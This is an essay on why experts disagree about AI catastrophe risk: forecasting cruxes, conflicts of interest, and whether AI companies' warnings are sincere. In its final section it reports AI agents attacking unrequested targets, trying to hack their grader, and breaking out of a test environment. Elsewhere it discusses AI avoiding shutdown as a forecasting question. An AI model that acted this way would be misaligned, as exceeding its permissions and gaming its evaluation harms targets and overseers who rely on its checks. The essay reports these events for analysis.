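A related score measures how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. Blake, a sceptic in the study, put the risk at 0.2 per cent, while Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9 per cent (both names are pseudonyms). One crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5 per cent, and a "no" would lower it to 19.4 per cent. Blake's estimate would stay within a fraction of a percentage point of 0.2 per cent either way.

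The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 points after a "yes" and shrink to about 19 after a "no". They put the chance of a "yes" at 22 per cent when their estimates were combined, so the expected gap was 21.7 points, only one point less than at the start. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the question would remove about 5 per cent of their disagreement. Yet it was the best question in the study for reducing disagreement, and ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

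### The strongest cruxes

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the most informative questions, and to one whose outcome is now known. At the start, the median estimate of the risk was 25 per cent in the concerned group and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics.

| By 2030 (concerned / sceptics) | Chance it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
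| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 per cent or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, which answered the mathematics question. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, but neither group had expected it to change their view of the risk much. So although most participants had considered the result unlikely, it has done little to settle the argument. Six other questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year and whether the government would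 require companies to test AI before release.

Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hacking by AI agents, but the answer also depends on whether the agents acted on their own initiative, which LeCun denies, and on how OpenAI responded. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who think AI is safe will tend to imagine a "yes" to such a question as a technicality, while people who fear AI will imagine something alarming. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly asked whether "avoiding shutdown" in the METR question meant keeping spare copies on several cloud services or breaking into secure computing centres, which would be much harder.

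People may also be poor at predicting how they will change their minds. Most of the concerned participants said new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but three lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention. They also predicted how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Their median answer was 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent an hour.

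### Closer over a thousand years

The groups disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. The institute asked both groups how likely AI was, within the next thousand years, to cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median answer was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

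| When the harm occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

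The agreement over a thousand years is real but limited, and it comes partly from counting outcomes much milder than extinction. The median estimates of the chance that AI would deliberately exterminate humanity by 2100 were 12 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The longer period also makes the forecasts even harder to test.

### Why the arguments changed so little

Each group trusted its own kind of expert. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group from whether AI safety researchers became less worried. If AI safety researchers halved their forecasts, the median sceptic would not change their own. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign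 of new evidence, so this trust need not be blind loyalty. But it does mean that each side discounted the other's judgement before hearing the details.

The two groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the end of a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside something more intelligent. One concerned participant called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

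An expert's assumption about what will happen if nobody intervenes can affect their risk estimate more than any fact about AI. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the risk is about 3 per cent. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the risk is about 67 per cent. Both calculations look careful, but the first assumes survival by default and the second assumes extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts.

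A reader of the institute's summary suggested that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past and can't simply point to precedent. Another reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for using them.

Lack of evidence is probably at least as important as either of these. Over eight weeks the participants exchanged many arguments but saw few new facts about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. And even a completely open-minded person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that she would later put the risk above 1 per cent, her average future forecast would already be above 0.1 per cent, and she should raise her forecast now.

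Scientists who can run experiments together seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several said that joint studies had shown when each side's theory held. The comparison is loose because the paper covers only 29 scholars, all of whom had completed a joint project.

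The AI study was also small, and the way it selected participants made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already heard arguments about AI risk in the tournament and still put the risk below 1 per cent, so anyone those arguments had persuaded would not have qualified as a sceptic. The study is therefore good evidence that some thoughtful people will not converge in eight weeks, but weak evidence about experts in general. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that personality, training and social incentives may have contributed, but did not measure how much.

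### Was it reasonable to hold firm?

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do when an equally well-informed and capable person reaches a different conclusion. On the conciliatory view, both should move towards each other. A standard example is two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither has a good reason to assume that the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. On the steadfast view, a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her conclusion, because another person's error doesn't weaken the evidence. But a person who has judged the evidence badly feels just as entitled to keep her conclusion.

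A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann doesn't show that either the sceptics or the concerned group was irrational, though it seems to support conciliation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the theorem applies to rational people who start with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities, and that such people must end up with the same probability. The two groups didn't meet these conditions, because they started with different priors and doubted each other's reasoning.

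Even participants who wanted to compromise would have had to choose how to calculate the middle. The ordinary average of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent. Averaging the odds geometrically, as the institute did to combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts of the crux, gives 1.7 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the two groups were equally well placed to judge the risk. The superforecasters had the better forecasting record, but the questions in one long-running study of their accuracy stayed open for an average of 214 days, while the question here extends to 2100. The concerned participants knew more about AI, but nobody has shown that such knowledge makes people better at forecasting catastrophes. Both groups therefore had some reason to keep their original views.

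The sceptics' low figure is harder to defend. Suppose a sceptic believes that the risk is 20 per cent if the concerned group is right and zero otherwise. Her forecast of 0.12 per cent then implies only a 0.6 per cent chance that the concerned group is right, which is remarkably low for a group of specialists. She could reply that the institute picked these specialists because they were worried. If she replaced the 20 per cent with the 3 per cent given by the tournament's AI experts, the implied chance would be 4 per cent, which is easier to justify.

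The concerned group's 20 per cent leaves more room for doubt. Someone who would otherwise say 30 per cent but gives the sceptics a one-in-three chance of being right would end up at about 20. But none of the participants who explained why they had lowered their forecasts mentioned the sceptics' forecasting record. One reader of the institute's summary thought that record should have counted for a lot, because a complicated argument that fails to persuade capable forecasters is probably not strong enough to rely on.

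### When the evidence comes from events

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that many people become more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model. He points out that this makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if something else surprises them, such as news that worried experts are leaving their jobs. People who fully expected the improvement have no such reason to change their minds.

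The LEAP panel offers a rough test of whether events move forecasters more than debate does. Between 2025 and 2026, experts on the panel raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 0.20 points on Silver's scale. Superforecasters, who may have been more surprised by recent progress, raised theirs by 0.39. The level they most often considered most likely rose from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, in 2025 to "technology of the century", the level of electricity, by 2026.

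Most individuals changed little, however. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. The panel's movement is also hard to compare with that of the 2023 groups, because it took place over nine months instead of eight weeks and concerned AI's importance instead of its danger. A superforecaster who now ranks AI with electricity may still think AI has almost no chance of causing human extinction.

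## How does a financial or career stake change what experts say?

Amodei, Huang and LeCun each run a company whose value depends partly on what people believe about AI. Critics often conclude that such a stake explains an expert's opinion. Researchers in law, accounting, finance and medicine have tested whether stakes influence opinions by comparing people with different interests who judged similar evidence. They found that interests did affect judgement, often in people who had good reason to be accurate. In AI the stakes are easy to document, but hardly anyone has measured how they affect experts' judgement.

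### Taking a side

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested how a role affects judgement by randomly assigning 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a reward for guessing well. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than the defendants they faced.

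The students were assigned to sides at random, so a selection effect can't explain the gap. They also gained by guessing accurately, so they were unlikely to have shaded their guesses for strategic reasons. The remaining explanation is motivated reasoning. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also found biased judgements of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

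Half of the student pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Experts who accuse the other camp of bias may therefore be just as biased.

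Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time and the investor's auditors 21 per cent. The difference is modest, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the client was imaginary, and nobody had to justify a decision.

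In another of their experiments, 56 people acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. They advised their clients and then gave the researchers a private valuation. They were offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million.

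Some agents earned a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the chance of future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client. With fewer than 20 agents on each pay scheme, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, it suggests that belonging to a side is enough to bias a judgement. So a professor with no shares in any AI company could be as loyal to a camp as an engineer who owns some.

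### Analysts who say two things

Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public for the first time and also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the law first allowed them to comment, analysts at the bank that had led a sale issued 50 per cent more "buy" recommendations on the new shares than analysts at other firms.

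Over two years, the shares those analysts recommended returned over 50 percentage points less than those recommended by outsiders, which is hard to explain if the analysts simply knew the companies better. Incompetence doesn't explain the gap either, because at 12 of 14 firms the analysts' recommendations did better when the company was not a client. Investors seem to have discounted the conflicted advice only partly, since a "buy" from the company's own bank still raised the share price by 2.7 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for one from outside.

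Poor advice can be sincere, because a bank may choose clients that its analysts honestly overrate. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, tested for sincerity by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts, since an analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be optimistic in both. Among analysts whose banks had ties to the company, those with the most favourable recommendations made the lowest earnings forecasts. This combination suits the company's managers, who like a "buy" rating and a forecast that is easy to beat. The favourable recommendations also influence small investors, who tend to take them at face value.

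This is strong evidence of strategic claims, and a similar test could work for AI. An executive might tell investors that a system can replace skilled staff, but tell a court that the same system is only a tool that needs constant supervision. An executive who made both claims in the same period would need to explain the contradiction.

### Honest trials, misleading totals

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored trials with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other trials were favourable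 on each measure, about 64 per cent of sponsored trials would find that the product worked and 67 per cent would reach a favourable conclusion.

The sponsored trials were no worse on the usual checks of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment. A company can bias the overall evidence without making any single trial unsound, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor or by paying only for trials it expects to favor the drug. These are selection effects on studies rather than people. But the conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their own results less well, which suggests that authors sometimes interpreted their data generously or worded their conclusions to please the sponsor. The review can't separate those two explanations, and it rates the evidence on conclusions as low in quality.

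*Industry Involvement and Transparency* found that the pattern persisted in the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of the trials that industry alone had paid for, and in 80.1 per cent of those where it had shared the cost. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because success may be one reason people cite a trial.

A careful reader can find nothing wrong with an AI company's test and still be misled. The reader also needs to know which other tests the company ran and which it decided not to run.

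### When honesty about a conflict backfires

The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that this can make matters worse. In their experiment, students acting as advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value to other students, who saw each jar only briefly and earned money for estimating accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and only some of their listeners knew it. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

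| Jars worth $18.16 on average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The advisers' private estimates hardly differed, so most of the exaggeration was strategic. Disclosure increased the exaggeration, and listeners didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Their average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice cancelled this out. But individual estimates were further from the truth because they were more scattered. An adviser with a stake can push people towards the right answer by accident, which is one reason exposing a motive does not refute a claim.

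Cain repeated the experiment with 261 people, using house prices in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately than the value of coins. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Listeners again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

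Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that some advisers who disclose a conflict of interest exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, while others feel free to mislead people they have warned. Disclosure can also put pressure on listeners to follow the advice. In another experiment, advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would gain from it. About 52 per cent of listeners followed this advice when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 per cent did when the adviser had disclosed it. Listeners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would be like accusing the adviser of corruption.

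Disclosing a conflict of interest worked better when people also heard from an adviser known to have no conflict. Some experiments have not found that disclosure does harm, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying.

Anyone can find out that Amodei and Andreessen have money in AI, but knowing this doesn't tell listeners how much to adjust for it, or even in which direction. The experiments give more support to hearing from someone without the same stake, and to asking each expert for the best case against their own position.

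### Who gains from which claim

Every camp in the AI debate has something at stake. The table lists the main interests, the claims they encourage, and opposing considerations. It shows where to look for bias, but it is not evidence that any particular person is biased.

| Group | What is at stake | Claims it rewards | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of frontier AI companies, such as Amodei and Altman | Shares, investment, customers | AI will soon be very powerful, and responsible companies should build it | Talk of danger invites regulation and lawsuits |
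| Chip and cloud companies, such as Nvidia | Sales of hardware and computing time | Progress needs more computing power and should not slow down | Customers who buy too much may stop buying |
| Investors against regulation, such as Andreessen | Shares in start-ups | AI brings large benefits and needs few rules | A disaster would damage their investments |
| Scientists who warn of catastrophe, and safety organisations | Grants, public attention, influence | The danger is serious, and research can reduce it | Many could earn more in industry |
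| Doubters of current methods, such as LeCun and Marcus | Rival start-ups, books, newsletters | Language models are a dead end | A general loss of faith in AI would also hurt rival start-ups |
| Those who expect slow adoption, such as Narayanan and Kapoor | Books, a newsletter, academic standing | AI will change society gradually | A sudden change would embarrass them |
| Critics of present harms, such as Bender and Gebru | Books, grants, academic standing | Future powers are hype, and current harms deserve attention | Their criticism can cost them industry jobs and funding |
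| Consultants | Fees for helping firms adopt AI | Every firm must reorganise now | Clients notice when projects fail |
| Writers, translators, programmers and others whose work AI can do | Jobs, fees, copyright income | AI's work is poor, unfair or unsafe | AI tools may make them more productive |

Nearly every position benefits somebody, so pointing out a motive can't settle which position is right. The same stake may also reward opposite claims. An AI company that calls its product dangerous may impress investors with the product's power, or frighten them with the prospect of restrictions. Anyone who attributes the company's warnings to its interests therefore has to show which effect is larger. Otherwise the explanation would fit equally well if the company had called its product harmless.

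The sums at stake vary enormously, but the size of a stake in dollars is a crude guide to how strongly it influences someone's judgement. In October 2025 a share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) puts the value of LeCun's company at about $3 billion. Book royalties and research grants are tiny in comparison, but a small organisation may depend on a single grant to survive, while a chief executive who is already rich could lose a fortune without any change in daily life.

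Donors who care about safety also pay for some of the evidence on what experts think. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of work on AI risk. It funded both the 2023 project that brought together sceptics and worried experts and the survey of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues. Neither produced the results that a funder eager to spread alarm would have wanted. But a funder can still influence a field by choosing which questions it studies, and a donor that worries about catastrophe will pay for more surveys about it.

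People and companies with a stake in AI also spend money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws and began with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. These donations show what the donors want from the law but not why, since a company might well support the same candidate whether it feared a catastrophe or hoped to burden its smaller rivals.

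### The price of speaking

A stake can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign when he left that year. Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, says Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and released most former staff from the promise.

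Kokotajlo's refusal to sign led to a statement against interest, a claim that loses the speaker money, position or standing. The refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said, since someone seeking profit would have signed, but it is not evidence that his forecasts are right. He also gained a reputation for integrity, though he could hardly have counted on that being worth $2 million. Alexander gives the more recent example of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions of dollars in equity.

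The public is more likely to hear about dramatic resignations than about employees who leave quietly because they find the company's promises exaggerated, so a list of worried leavers is weak evidence of what leavers in general think. Resignations also change the mix of views inside the company. If 30 of 100 researchers are very worried and half of those 30 resign, the worried share falls from 30 to about 18 per cent. The remaining researchers sound calmer as a group, although none of them has changed their mind.

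OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details.

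The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that the company objected to how he communicated with it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

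Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, but a broad secrecy rule can also stop researchers from telling an evaluator what it needs to know. To judge the case, an outsider would have to see the messages and learn how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by staff who do not work on safety. Whatever the reason, other employees have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs over what they shared, and some may keep their worries to themselves, though nobody has measured how many.

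Secrecy hides more than bad news about safety. An employee who privately thinks a new model is disappointing also has shares to protect, and one who has seen an astonishing result can't publish it. Outsiders who hear little from inside a company therefore can't assume that its employees are alarmed.

### What stakes have done in AI

AI research relies heavily on industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could identify, more than half had received support from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's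 share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

A professor who hopes for a grant from a company, or needs access to its model, has a reason not to annoy it. But these studies measure how much researchers depend on companies, not whether that dependence changes their conclusions. Showing an effect would require a comparison like Cochrane's, between funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same question.

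There is more direct evidence about selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before a launch. A company that does this can publish only the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Selective reporting of drug trials misleads in a similar way, even though each result may be genuine. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, so they had a stake too, but their motives matter less because other people can check their count.

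Forecasts show much less sign of being influenced by a stake. Profession made little difference to the forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues, which included employees of AI companies, though these volunteers may not resemble the executives with the largest holdings. Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that people can fear AI without owning shares in an AI company, but it doesn't establish that the two groups are equally worried, because Alexander compares it with individual cases rather than a survey of company staff.

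It is well established that AI companies have limited what their employees could say and have been able to choose which results the public saw. We can still only infer from other fields that a stake changes what experts *believe* about AGI or catastrophe. The inference is reasonable, because the auditors showed bias in cases chosen for their ambiguity, and the question of what AI will do by 2050 is also highly ambiguous. But the experiments don't show how large the effect is among AI experts, or which way it pushes them when a stake rewards two opposite claims.

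Researchers could find out more by recording people's forecasts before they join an AI company, a university or a safety organisation, and asking again two years later. If recruits drifted towards their new employer's view, their stake in the job might have changed their judgement, or they might have seen evidence that outsiders lack. Showing the same evidence to people who had turned down a similar job would help separate these explanations.

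## Are the AI companies' warnings sincere or self-serving?

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and within days there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026). In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future".

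By 12 September Amodei thought the time had come. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction, as VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

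On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

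David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models cannot.

A warning can be sincere and still serve the company that gives it. There is good evidence that many of the people who give these warnings believe them, but much less evidence that the remedies they propose are free of self-interest. Neither point does much to establish how dangerous AI is.

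### Three ways to profit from a warning

Critics have suggested three ways in which a company might gain by calling its own product dangerous, and each predicts different behaviour.

One explanation is that the warnings advertise how powerful the companies' products are. A system capable of ending civilisation could presumably also do a firm's routine office work. The blogger Trent writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and "it is called 'existential risk'". An Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), named the companies' expected stock market listings as one possible reason for the alarm. If advertising is the explanation, warnings should cluster around launches and share sales, dwell on what the product can do, and require little sacrifice from the company.

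Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which fits the view that the warnings are self-serving. The essay's content fits that view less well. Amodei wrote at length about OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them, and he admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. These accounts are unlikely to attract business customers. Anthropic also postponed releases and delayed the first main stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay looks like a real sacrifice, though outsiders can't tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start on time.

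Recent events could also explain the timing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several from the months before the July letter. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June it disclosed that its AI was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. People who feared AI would have spoken up after this news whether or not a share sale was near. But the April announcement was also good advertising for Anthropic, so a sceptic can argue that most of these events fit the self-interested explanation too.

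Critics also suspect the companies of distracting the public. Alexander summarises the charge as saying that newspaper coverage of human extinction takes space from coverage of plagiarism or water use. If the warnings do distract people, those who hear about extinction would care less about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence about the public, but it may not apply to legislators, who have a fixed number of days in a session and may well drop one bill to make room for another.

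The theory also predicts that the companies will keep quiet about present harms, and the evidence for this is mixed. Days before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published a report on customers who had used its model for fraud, surveillance and hacking. But those are crimes by other people. The company has more reason to avoid discussing harms it would cause itself, such as copying writers' work or using a town's water.

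The most popular suspicion is Sacks's, and it has support in well-regarded economic research. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman added in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule hurts its competitors more. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused large ones of agreeing to high industry-wide wages because their mechanised mines could afford them and small mines could not.

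Suppose audits and resident evaluators cost any AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would lose 0.1 per cent of it, and a start-up with revenue of $40 million would lose half. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, complains that safety rules burden start-ups more heavily, according to eNCA. In a 2023 passage quoted by Fisher and Severini, Andreessen described chief executives who hoped to form "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". People who favour regulation also worry that large companies could shape the rules to their advantage. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

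VandeHei and Allen note that AI companies are asking for limits on themselves, which businesses have usually fought, and conclude that "maybe we should believe them". But Salop and Scheffman's argument implies that a company can gain from a costly rule if it hurts rivals more, so we can't judge the company's sincerity from its request without knowing who else would pay. If capture is the motive, we should expect companies to favour rules with high fixed costs, resist exemptions for small firms, and oppose any rule that would hurt them more than their rivals.

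### Alexander's reply

In October Alexander called all of these stories "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

People outside the AI companies also worry about the danger, which shows that the companies did not invent it. But the companies could still exploit that worry without Bengio and hundreds of academics being in on the plan. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. The Baptists' sincerity was not evidence that the bootleggers were sincere. Andreessen draws a similar distinction between "naive ideologues" and "self-interested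 opportunists".

Alexander is careless in places. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he resigned in 2023 and began warning full-time. Alexander also mentions in brackets that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company. He is inviting readers to discount LeCun's opinion because of his stake, though he objects in the same essay to people doing this to Amodei.

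His evidence about the leaders' past is much better. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was debating strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. The plan resembles what Amodei proposed nine years later, and in 2017 he had no company of his own to protect. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to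 humanity's continued existence.

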